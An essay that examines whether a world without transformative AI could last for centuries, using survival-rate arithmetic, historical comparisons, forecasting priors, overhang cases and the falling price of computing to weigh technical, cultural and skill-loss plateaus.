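# Could a world without transformative AI last for centuries?

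## What a lasting plateau would be

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a long period in which people use AI but it does not change society as deeply as farming or factories did. This might happen because the science gets too hard, because people lose the skills to carry on, or because societies forbid further work. The plateau might be a delay, long compared with a human life, before AI transforms society anyway, or it might last indefinitely, with people in the year 3000 still using systems not much more consequential than today's. Because the two would look alike for the first century or so, the case for either has to rest mostly on argument and historical comparison.

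*Transformative AI* is the usual name for AI that would end a plateau, and its arrival is called a *transition*. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers the AI's effects and leaves open how it works. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the term for that reason, since AI might remake society without reaching human-level ability. Conversely, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a survey from Google DeepMind, allow that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most cognitive work, might matter no more than the internet or the smartphone. A world with AGI of that kind would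 still be on a plateau.

AI could become as important as electricity without ending the plateau. Electricity and the steam engine are what economists call general-purpose technologies, which start out with much room for improvement, spread into many uses and lead to further inventions elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place them a level below the agricultural and industrial revolutions. When they plot world output and the capacity to make war over some four thousand years, the industrial revolution bends both lines as no other technological change does. It is also unclear, as they complain, how much change would count as "comparable". If ordinary AI made the world steadily richer, it would eventually become hard to say whether the definition had been met.

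On their account, transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo them with the knowledge and resources it has. A lasting plateau therefore has to hold every year, because a single transition would end it.

### What would have to stop

Talk of AI "stopping" conflates improvement in the best systems, the spread of AI through the economy, and research as a whole. Any one of these could stop while the others continued.

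By a plateau, forecasters mostly mean one in AI abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an OECD scenario called "Progress stalls", in which existing methods hit fundamental limits after 2025. Larger training runs might bring smaller and smaller gains, computing resources might run short, investors might pull out, or no major new algorithm might appear. The systems of 2030 are then much like those of 2025, and people still have to write detailed prompts, supply context and check the results. The scenario ends in 2030, though, and several of its causes could easily pass, because investors could return, firms could build more chip factories, or someone could find a new algorithm.

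A firm limit on the best model's abilities would guarantee a plateau only if it were low enough. If models stopped improving at about human level while computing power kept growing, companies could run millions of copies and have them work together, which might still be enough for a transition. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such groups could outperform their members, and on which kinds of problem.

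The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats AI capability and adoption as separate uncertainties. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", two of its five scenarios, AI progress slows by 2030. In "Slow Burn" few organisations adopt AI and the economic effect is small, while in "Open Frontier" many do and AI displaces a considerable number of workers. Falling costs could make such wide adoption possible. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing a given job needs by a factor of about three. The cost of a fixed AI workload therefore falls at least fourfold a year. A job that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Today's abilities would become cheap and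 common even if the most advanced systems never improved. The figures might prove too optimistic, as Genewein and colleagues admit, if most useful work needs ever larger models. But if existing systems turned out to be good enough once they were nearly free, AI could still transform society without further advances in capability.

Those price cuts also come from research, in chip design and in algorithms, so if all research ceased, prices would settle too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this broadest kind of stop in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Closing the AI laboratories would not count as such a stop if neuroscience, physics and chip-making carried on.

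Research can also stall while people keep working on it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-range prediction, describes worlds of steady growth, exponential growth and "Stagnation", in which bottlenecks multiply and harden faster than innovations can clear them. Laboratories in a stagnant world might be as busy as ever. Renewed interest could restart research that people had abandoned, but it wouldn't by itself end stagnation, because people would already be making the effort.

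### Where such worlds fit in existing typologies

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a "posthuman" condition, by which he means a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. In one version of the plateau, technology stays near its present level. In the other, it rises well above that level but stops rising before it fundamentally changes the human condition. He finds both unlikely, partly because something would have to block every route to further technological progress.

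His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses the broader heading "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the feasible maximum. This could happen in three ways. In unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its technology and never regains it. In plateauing, progress flattens out permanently somewhere above the present level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation collapses and rebuilds endlessly. Only plateauing looks like an AI plateau from the start. The other two would also prevent transformative AI, but people might have no AI at all for long stretches.

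*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes "status quo trajectories", in which civilisation stays broadly similar to its current state into the distant future. Like any account of a plateau, it has to settle whether the status quo means that the state of the world stays the same or that its trends continue. A steady trend in technology, compounded over centuries, would probably lead to a civilisation very unlike the present one, and some forecasts of transformative AI simply extend the old trend in computer hardware. The paper chooses a restrictive sense, with no radical change in either the state of civilisation or its underlying trends, so that its important features remain recognisable to people today. This still allows some variation, since a world population of either 9.5 billion or 13.5 billion in 2100 would count as status quo. Baum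 and colleagues doubt that any reasonable version of the status quo will persist over the long term, but they grant that they may underestimate how durable civilisation is. An AI plateau is less demanding than their status quo in one respect, because it allows medicine or energy to change beyond recognition as long as AI does not cause the change.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, comes closest to describing a lasting plateau. It begins with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these two premises, and the paper considers four ways to do so. Two of them reject the first premise. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity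 bans the research that would make it so. The paper's time frame is a few thousand years, while the government scenarios extend only to 2030, and this longer period makes both plateaus much harder to defend.

Each of these schemes puts the ceiling at a different level. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival, so AI that reorganised the economy as thoroughly as steam did, but never became that dangerous, would be transformative without ending their technical plateau. Bostrom's technological maturity is a far higher ceiling, and a society could go through transformative AI and then stagnate below that level. An argument that one kind of plateau cannot last may therefore fail for another. An AI plateau should be somewhat easier to believe in than Bostrom's, because it has to rule out only AI, and not also biotechnology, nanotechnology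 and everything else that could remake human life.

### What could cause one

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish two kinds of plateau, and their terms can be applied to transformative AI. A technical plateau comes from scientific or engineering barriers, and a cultural plateau comes from a ban, a taboo or some other social decision. The distinction is not sharp, because science needs money, talent and suitable norms as well as facts that somebody could discover. They leave it to the reader to decide which kind of plateau it is when a field withers for lack of funding. The choice matters little for their purpose, which is to estimate the chance of survival. It matters more for how long a plateau would last, because a single rich patron could end a shortage of money but could not remove a natural barrier.

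Lost expertise is a third cause, and it fits neither heading well. AI might be possible and legal in a world where nobody still knew how to make the chips or train the models. Much of this skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people pass on through practice and contact and never fully write down, so it can disappear even if the manuals survive. A catastrophe could cause this loss, as could a long quiet period in which experts retired without successors.

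Baum and colleagues examine plateaus in farming and industry that follow a catastrophe, and their framework would also work for AI. Survivors may never lose a skill, may lose it and later recover it, or may lose it for good. The chance of recovery also changes over time. Farming might return most easily in the first generations, while people remember what it can do and still have good crop varieties, or it might return more easily later, once damaged soils have healed. The paper's curves are only illustrative. Recovery may get harder or easier the longer a plateau lasts, and the pattern may differ between chip-making and wheat farming.

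One cause can also replace another. Suppose a ban on advanced AI holds for a hundred years and then breaks down. If people have lost the relevant skills by then, the plateau continues for a different reason.

### The starting level in December 2026

A plateau that began in December 2026 would start with highly capable AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For software work, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new figure at about a working week, doubling roughly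 every 3.6 months. That already exceeds the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls and AI in 2030 does jobs that take people hours. AI has also solved a famous open problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this proof alongside the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI's judgment is less advanced. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone can download "open-weight" models, a field in which China leads, so capable systems are already on machines around the world, beyond the control of the companies that trained them.

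### A century, several centuries, for ever

How long a plateau could last is more than one question, because evidence for a plateau of one length often gives little reason to expect a longer one.

One stubborn obstacle may be enough reason to expect a century without transformative AI. Critics of current methods suggest that language models may never learn to plan, however large they get, or that developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remark that such points may bear on the next few decades rather than on millennia. That seems right. A century is three or four working lifetimes, and a problem that took eighty years to solve would fill most of it. So would a treaty that stayed in force for a couple of generations after its signers died.

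A single obstacle looks too weak to hold back transformative AI for several centuries, since each new generation of researchers can try again to overcome it. The cause of a lasting plateau has to renew itself. Either discovery keeps getting harder about as fast as people add effort, or institutions pass a ban on to generations who never saw the danger that prompted it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore require that a ban be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties have reason to keep it. History provides some evidence on this timescale, since some societies held technologies back for generations and progress in some fields came to require more resources.

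No historical record is long enough to show that something lasts for ever, so the argument has to be about the *exit rate*, the chance per year that a plateau ends, given that it has lasted until then. A low exit rate is enough for a long plateau, but a permanent one needs a rate that keeps falling quickly towards zero. Even a permanent plateau on Earth would have a time limit, since Baum and colleagues note that the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. A civilisation might also die out much sooner without ever having had a transition, but that would show only that it ran out of time. Bostrom asks anyone who doubts that some difficult technology will ever arrive whether they doubt that people could build it at all, or are only unsure when. He asks whether they would still expect failure after 50 years, after 200, and after 10,000.

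## What makes a state permanent rather than long

How quickly the exit rate would have to fall is a matter of arithmetic. A plateau with a 1% chance of ending this year has a 99% chance of reaching the next, and its chance of reaching some later year t is the product of all the yearly chances of survival on the way. When the exit rates are small, that product is very nearly

S(t) = exp(−Λ(t))

The chance that the plateau still holds after t years is S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. Λ(t) is the accumulated exit rate, the sum of the yearly exit rates up to year t. S(t) depends only on this total. Fifty years at 2% and a hundred years at 1% both add up to 1, so in either case the chance that the plateau still holds is exp(−1), or about 37%.

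If the exit rate stays at 1% a year, 37% of plateaus last a century and only 0.7% last five. At 0.1% a year, 90% last a century and 61% last five. Nobody could tell these two rates apart by watching a plateau for a decade or two, yet the difference determines whether a plateau is likely to last five centuries. If the rate is constant, a plateau that has lasted a thousand years has the same chance of lasting another century as one that began yesterday. Every plateau also ends eventually at any constant rate, however small. At one in a million a year, half of all plateaus would outlast 690,000 years, but the yearly risks would still add up without limit, so the chance of survival would approach zero.

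### The test for permanence

A plateau has some chance of lasting forever if, and only if, its accumulated exit rate stays finite over endless time. This is because its chance of surviving is exp(−x), where x is the accumulated exit rate, and exp(−x) approaches zero only as x grows without limit. The philosopher Toby Ord gives this condition in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. The usual definition of a hazard rate rules out an infinite lifetime because it assumes that every lifetime ends, but Ord points out that one can drop this assumption.

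A plateau can be certain to end eventually even if its exit rate keeps falling. Suppose the exit rate t years into a plateau is 1/(t+50). It starts at 2% a year and falls to 1% after 50 years and 0.2% after 450. The accumulated rate is the natural logarithm of (t+50)/50, so the chance of survival is 50/(t+50), which is 9% after 500 years and 1% after 5,000. Because the logarithm grows without limit, though very slowly, the chance of survival approaches zero and no such plateau is permanent.

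Now suppose that the rate starts at 1% a year and itself shrinks by 1% a year. Its total over all future time is the starting rate divided by the speed at which it shrinks, 0.01/0.01, or 1. With that total, 37% of plateaus never end. Nearly all the exits come in the first few centuries, and after 500 years the rate is down to about one in 15,000 a year. Other patterns of decline also pass the test. For example, a rate of 50/(t+50)² starts at the same 2% as the example that failed, but it falls with the square of time, and its total is also 1.

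| Exit rate per year | Last 100 years | Last 500 years | Last 5,000 years | Last for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically none | none |
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | none |
| 1/(t+50) | 33% | 9% | 1% | none |
| 50/(t+50)² | 51% | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, shrinking by 1% a year | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

Plateaus with a constant rate of 0.1% have the best chance of reaching 500 years, yet all of them eventually end. Whether a plateau lasts for centuries depends more on the size of the rate than on whether the rate passes the test for permanence.

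The test is also hard to pass. If the rate at which plateaus end starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 1% a year, it has to halve every 69 years, indefinitely. If it shrank by only 0.1% a year from the same start, the yearly rates would add up to 10 and about one plateau in 22,000 would be permanent. No plateau is permanent if the rate always stays above some fixed level greater than zero. Adding a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year to the first case cuts the surviving share from 37% to 14% over ten thousand years and to practically nothing over a hundred thousand. Lost skills or hardening institutions might lower the rate for a while, but a permanent plateau needs something that keeps lowering it.

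Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow band between extinction and a posthuman condition. This comparison holds even for plateaus with a 37% chance of lasting forever, because the chance of survival can never rise as the period lengthens. The stronger claim, that a rupture becomes practically certain, requires the accumulated exit rate to grow without limit. Bostrom acknowledges this when he writes that a pattern of repeated collapse and recovery must eventually break unless the chance of a breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate".

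He doubts that this would happen with such cycles, because some finely calibrated mechanism would have to keep knocking civilisation down without ever destroying it or letting it escape the cycle. He thinks a plateau is a little more likely to last, since a very stable political system, with far greater powers of surveillance and population control than today's, might preserve things as they are. He also allows that other yearly risks could fall, such as the risk of extinction, which might drop sharply once superintelligent planners and self-sustaining space colonies exist.

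A plateau rules out the planners but not necessarily the colonies, and *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes how growing by colonization could meet the test for permanence. When a population grows exponentially, its risk from disasters falls exponentially, and some populations survive indefinitely. But a ban on AI that has to hold in a thousand settlements can fail in any of them, so expansion might make extinction less likely while making a transition to transformative AI more likely. Bostrom's stronger claim seems a reasonable default, but it assumes that some chance of change never goes away. That assumption is plausible for human societies, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

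### Collapse, recovery and extinction

Not every exit from a plateau leads to transformative AI. A small chain of states keeps track of the alternatives. From a plateau, the world can move to a transition, to a collapse of civilisation or straight to extinction. From a collapse it can move to recovery or to extinction. Recovery leads back to a plateau, on which people again have AI of roughly the old kind and again face some barrier or ban. Transition and extinction are *absorbing states*, which means that nothing leads out of them. (A society might lose transformative AI later, but the plateau would already have ended.)

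Suppose for now that extinction is impossible and the world recovers from every collapse to a new plateau. If one exit in four is a transition and the other three are collapses, the chance of no transition after n exits is (3/4)ⁿ. That is 24% after five exits, 6% after ten and 0.3% after twenty. Because this chance keeps shrinking towards zero, a transition is eventually certain, and would be even if only one exit in a thousand were a transition. It may still be a long way off. If plateaus last a century on average and each recovery takes 300 years, the average wait is four plateaus and three recoveries, or 1,300 years.

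This assumes that each plateau ends, so the exit rate from the plateau must fail the test for permanence. It also assumes that the chance of a transition does not fall too fast from one round to the next, as it might if each collapse destroyed knowledge that the next society needed.

Now suppose one collapse in ten is final, because everyone dies or the survivors never rebuild. If one exit in four is a transition, the chance of ever reaching a transition drops from 100% to 77%. If only one exit in twenty is, the chance drops to 34%, because the world goes through more collapses before it reaches a transition, and any of them could be final.

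Bostrom would expect very few of the collapses that humanity survives to be permanent. He finds it hard to think of a plausible one from which humanity could never rebuild. History is weak evidence for this because, as he notes, every past collapse was local and other advanced societies could carry on.

Extinction might also come directly, without a survivable collapse first. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute models in which stagnation carries no risk. They argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the overall risk, because it brings protective technologies sooner and makes people rich enough to spend more on safety. A world that halted all development would keep its existing dangers and get neither benefit. An AI plateau is a milder case, since vaccines and incomes could still improve. But permanence depends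 on the combined risk of every exit, so even a society that had somehow made AI impossible for good would have to keep reducing its yearly risk of a civilisation-ending war forever to have any chance of a permanent plateau.

### Why ignorance looks like a falling rate

So far we have assumed that the exit rate is known, but people living on a plateau wouldn't know theirs. If they give equal odds to 2% and 0.1% a year, their expected rate starts at 1.05%. The chance of a century passing without an exit is 14% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. If a century does pass without an exit, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, raises the probability of the lower rate to 0.90/(0.90+0.14), or 87%. The expected rate falls to 0.35%, and the estimated chance of lasting the next century rises from 52% to 80%, even though the plateau is no more stable than before.

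Ord works out a more general case, in which the true rate is constant and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some ceiling. After a long time t, the expected rate approaches 1/t, whatever the ceiling was. This is close to the earlier example of 1/(t+50), which falls too slowly for permanence. People on such a plateau should expect it to last longer the longer it has lasted, but should still be sure that it will end. With only two candidate rates, the effect wears off much sooner because the expected rate cannot drop below 0.1%. After a few more centuries, further survival barely lowers it.

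People who don't know the exit rate may even mistake a weakening plateau for a strengthening one. Ord finds that if the true rate rises in proportion to time, or to any fixed power of time, uncertainty about its scale can still make the expected rate fall. A long past stops being a good sign only when the true rate grows exponentially, as human mortality does in old age. Cheaper chips might therefore weaken a barrier for generations while its growing age made it look more secure. People would have to examine the barrier or the ban itself to find out whether the plateau was becoming more secure. Ord mentions repeated experiments as another way to tell, but those would require more than one world.

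### A plateau already centuries old

The crudest forecast of how much longer a plateau will last uses only its age. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the wall's life. If it did, the wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. The wall came down twenty years later. For 95% confidence, the range widens to between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. A 300-year-old plateau would have a 50% chance of lasting at least another 300 years, and a 95% chance of lasting between about 8 and 11,700 more.

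Gott accepts that the rule fails for a wedding guest, because the guest is there to see the marriage begin. Anyone who asks in December 2026 how long an AI plateau starting now would last is in much the same position, though someone who asked in 2326 might not be.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that even then the argument establishes very little. Among things picked without regard to age, half will be in the first half of their lives. But once an observer knows how old a particular thing is, the forecast depends on which total lifetimes were plausible beforehand, excluding those it has already outlived. Gott's numbers follow only if no particular length of time stands out. In 1999 Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, with odds of two to one in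 Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Human institutions have typical time scales too, such as the length of a career or the turnover of leaders, so Gott's rule is a poor guide to how long a ban will last. A scientific barrier that nobody understands is closer to the cases where Caves would accept the rule. The answer also depends a good deal on the assumed mechanism. In a model that Ord credits to the writer Nassim Taleb, a thing's strength drifts up and down at random until it hits a fatal minimum. If bans worked like that, a 300-year-old ban would last a median of 900 more years.

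Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, brings in some outside evidence about how long ambitious research takes. It forecasts the arrival of AGI, not of transformative AI. Each year of AI research since 1956 counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures, the estimated chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v)

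Here 1/N is the estimate before any trials, and v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how much evidence it takes to change that estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an initial estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

Davidson mostly uses a v of 1 and an N of about 300. That N is based partly on a list of eleven major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years, and Davidson then adjusts for the list's bias toward successes. If a plateau began in 2026 and was still going in 2326, there would have been 370 failed years, and the chance of success in the next year would be 1/670. The plateau would have an even chance of lasting roughly another 670 years, more than double what Gott's rule gives. Davidson warns against expecting things to last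 just as long again as they already have, because people often had good reason from the outset to expect them to last a long time. For example, it would be a mistake to expect a month-old building to stand for only one more month.

By design, the framework leaves out how close researchers already are to AGI, so its central estimate, an 8% chance by 2036, is of little use as a forecast today. It is more useful for showing what could make a world without AGI permanent. If research inputs grow without limit, repeated trials will eventually produce AGI unless it is impossible. Davidson therefore puts an initial weight of 10 to 20% on impossibility, and each failed trial raises it. With the central N, a weight of 20% in 1956 becomes 23% by 2020 and, by the same arithmetic, would reach 36% by 2326. But judged from 1956, the chance of a permanent plateau is the 20% assumed at the start.

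If the inputs stop growing, the exit rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Davidson also considers defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. A workforce of constant size would keep adding researcher-years, but each doubling of the total would take twice as long as the one before, so trials would become rarer but never stop. If trials are defined by computing power and the largest systems stop growing, there are no further trials and the exit rate from this source is zero.

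A fully effective ban would also stop the count of failed attempts, because a year in which nobody may try doesn't count as one. After three centuries of prohibition, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI in the first year of renewed research would still be about 1/370, the same as in 2026. The ban's duration might be a reason to expect it to continue, but it would not be evidence that AGI is hard to build.

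## The view that progress eventually ends any plateau

In Davidson's estimates, research has some chance of success in each year that people try. Bostrom makes a stronger claim in his Technological Completion Conjecture, that humanity will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as scientific and technological efforts do not "effectively cease". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. If transformative AI is possible in this sense, the conjecture implies that people will eventually be able to build it.

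Progress could end a plateau even if nobody were working on AI. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive indirectly, or to become so easy as instruments and understanding improve that a tiny effort is enough. If governments closed every AI laboratory, then three centuries later neuroscientists would still know far more about the brain, and weather-forecasting computers would be far cheaper. A small group might then combine the two to build transformative AI in a few years.

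Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people work on it, which for AI would mean a permanent technical plateau. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues, as under a permanent ban on AI alone. A plateau could also last if all research effectively ceased, but that would not make the conjecture false, because it only applies if research continues.

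Another gap in the argument is that, as Bostrom says, obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a society might know exactly how to build a system capable of them, and even keep a working one in a guarded laboratory, without going through a transition.

### Physical law, difficulty and complexity

Bostrom supports the conjecture with an argument by elimination. He identifies three things that could make technology level off for good: physical law, sheer difficulty and a collective decision to stop. He doubts all three, and he doubts the third because the decision would have to be worldwide and permanent. His conclusion concerns the whole "posthuman" condition, so the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI.

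Physical law is the easiest obstacle to dismiss. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) cites the human brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, as proof that a small, low-power device can support human intelligence. The brain proves this only for living tissue, though, and *Making AI Inevitable*, by Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University, notes that philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that anything non-biological could be intelligent. Bostrom answers in his later book *Superintelligence* that people could still reach superintelligence by improving biological brains. That preserves his general claim but doesn't show that AI could get there. A better answer is that a machine that ran factories and did most of the world's research would end the plateau whether or not it understood anything. An objector would have to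 show that machines cannot do this work, which has become hard to argue now that they prove famous theorems.

Bostrom argues that if the only difficulty is a great many hard steps, getting through them will take a long time but not forever, provided each step is feasible by itself. This seems right, but it puts no limit on the delay, so it does little to settle whether a plateau could last for centuries. If there were ten steps, and the first took a year and each of the others took twice as long as the one before, every step would be feasible but the whole sequence would take 1,023 years.

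Only an unusual kind of difficulty could last forever. Bostrom describes systems so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or assemble them from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire because each safeguard adds complexity. Adding guards at a secret site, for example, also raises the chance that one of them is a spy. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software has run into roughly this kind of barrier.

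AI doesn't look much like such a system so far. Developers train models by making huge numbers of small corrections, and a model that is wrong in places is often still useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and finds that the best models had improved at a fairly steady rate. A year's gain was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A complexity barrier might still lie ahead, though, since we would expect to see steady progress until we reached it.

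Some advances are hard to split into smaller steps, but people make them anyway. Optical cables improved through a series of designs, most of which needed one important change from the previous design. The move from the third generation to the fourth needed three changes at once. It came late, but capacity then rose quickly back to the old trend. A step that required thirty simultaneous changes might take much longer, but it's hard to say how large a step must be to be impossible.

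Bostrom's strongest point is that a complexity barrier would have to block every route forward. An AI plateau would require blocking only the routes to AI, but there are several. Researchers might find a new way for machines to learn, or get large numbers of existing models to work together. They might also copy a brain. Bostrom describes cutting a brain into thin slices, scanning them, and combining the scans with a model of how neurons behave to run the whole network on a computer. With more computing power, researchers would need to understand less about how the brain works.

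These routes can fail together, though. All of them probably need plenty of cheap computing, so a barrier in chip-making might block them all. They also need a society that can support the work. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter thought that societies collapse when extra complexity is no longer worth the resources it takes. Bostrom considers an adapted version of this argument, in which technology levels off instead, and replies that the necessary technologies may not require a society much more complex than today's. That is plausible for AI, provided society can maintain its current complexity.

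### When one method levels off

Predictions that AI will plateau are often about large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) expects these models to fall short of transformative AI. He still thinks transformative AI will obviously come at some point, because people could eventually run brain-like algorithms on chips. Those algorithms might not need enormous machines, since he estimates that a single good graphics processor already does more calculations per second than a brain.

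Byrnes adds that AI looked very different ten or twenty years ago, and that another ten or twenty years would be more than enough time to invent, refine and scale up methods that are now undeveloped or don't exist. He concludes that people who expect language models to level off shouldn't be sure that transformative AI is more than two decades away.

The argument should be stronger over three centuries, which contain fifteen twenty-year periods. If each period had an independent 10% chance of producing the missing method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 79%. But the periods might not be independent. People might stop paying for new methods after the first few disappointments, or all the methods they thought of might share a flaw. Budgets also grew quickly over the last twenty years, and they might not keep doing so.

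In June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He observes that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet none of them will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that a transition requires. A plateau in those abilities could go unnoticed for a long time, because scores would still rise every year, as they do on the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed. Rising scores are therefore weaker evidence against a plateau than they appear to be.

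### What builds up during a stall

AI's inputs could keep improving while AI itself stalled. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, points out that chips, energy and skilled people serve many industries and may keep accumulating through a slump in AI. When somebody finds a new method or investors return, progress could be explosive because far more of these resources would be available. Leicht asks what would have happened if language models had appeared when computing was a hundred times more cost-effective. At the recent pace of chip improvement, a stall of about eleven years would produce that difference.

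An *overhang* is a stock of unused hardware or methods that builds up during a halt and allows a fast jump when the halt ends. Leicht also describes an overhang of adoption. If people kept building today's AI into offices and public services during the stall, they could put its successor to work almost at once.

He expects any plateau to be temporary "as long as some progress still happens", because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make AI profitable enough to attract money again. That condition is a smaller version of Bostrom's. The argument is persuasive for a slump of a decade or so, when chip factories stay open and the experts are still alive. Over centuries, much of the dispute is about whether some progress would still happen.

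Jumps of this kind have been rare in other technologies. Among several hundred charts of costs, output and record performance, only the one for the land speed record shows an outside interruption followed by clearly faster growth. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry switched to war production, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching its old trend.

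The jet car is a good example of Bostrom's indirect route, since a large industry solved the problem for its own reasons and a few enthusiasts borrowed the solution. It's a worse guide to how soon somebody would use an overhang in AI. Record cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most and have no military value, so nobody was in a great hurry to build one.

Navies provide a disputed second case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft improved greatly and made aircraft carriers more useful. By one count, the tonnage of the United States Navy then rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. This growth looks like an overhang, but the obvious explanation is the Second World War. The figures are also unreliable, because they mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

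Other interruptions did not lead to a jump. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although good price data are missing. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules drove up the cost of new reactors. Its supporters hope that looser rules would cut costs by a factor of ten. If the earlier trend had continued unseen, they would fall by a factor closer to a million. However, engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, which one could reasonably call an overhang of methods.

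There are good reasons to expect jumps in progress to be rare. Investors leave a field that governments have closed, and students choose other careers. Progress in the field's inputs may slow too. Aircraft makers wanted jet engines whether or not anyone raced cars, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for some other chips. A long halt in AI would therefore probably slow the hardware improvements that are supposed to accumulate during it.

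A plateau can end without a jump, so this record counts mostly against a fast ending. It also weakens the idea that the exit rate must climb steadily during a plateau, because the stock of inputs might hardly grow. An overhang could even prolong a ban. Barnett suggests that people who foresaw a sudden leap in AI might hesitate to lift the ban and extend it repeatedly. Lifting it would become more frightening as the overhang grew.

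### How long a price can keep AI out of reach

Since every likely route needs computing, a plateau might rest on its price. A treaty could make chips scarce and expensive, or the missing method could need far more computing than anyone can afford. If the price halves every h years, a barrier that multiplies the cost by k lasts for

T = h × log₂(k)

where log₂(k) is the number of halvings that it takes to cancel the increase.

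Barnett imagines an international ban that raises the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, or elevenfold. By his figures, the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. About three and a half halvings would cancel the increase, so the ban would keep costs above their old level for only 7 to 10 years.

A millionfold fall in the price of computing takes about 20 halvings, or 50 years if the price halves every two and a half years. Barnett estimates that training human-level AI will eventually take 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He bases this on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and nobody has shown that so little computing is enough. But if he is right, a barrier that raised the cost a millionfold would bring it to $1 trillion, and 50 years of ordinary hardware progress would bring it back to $1 million.

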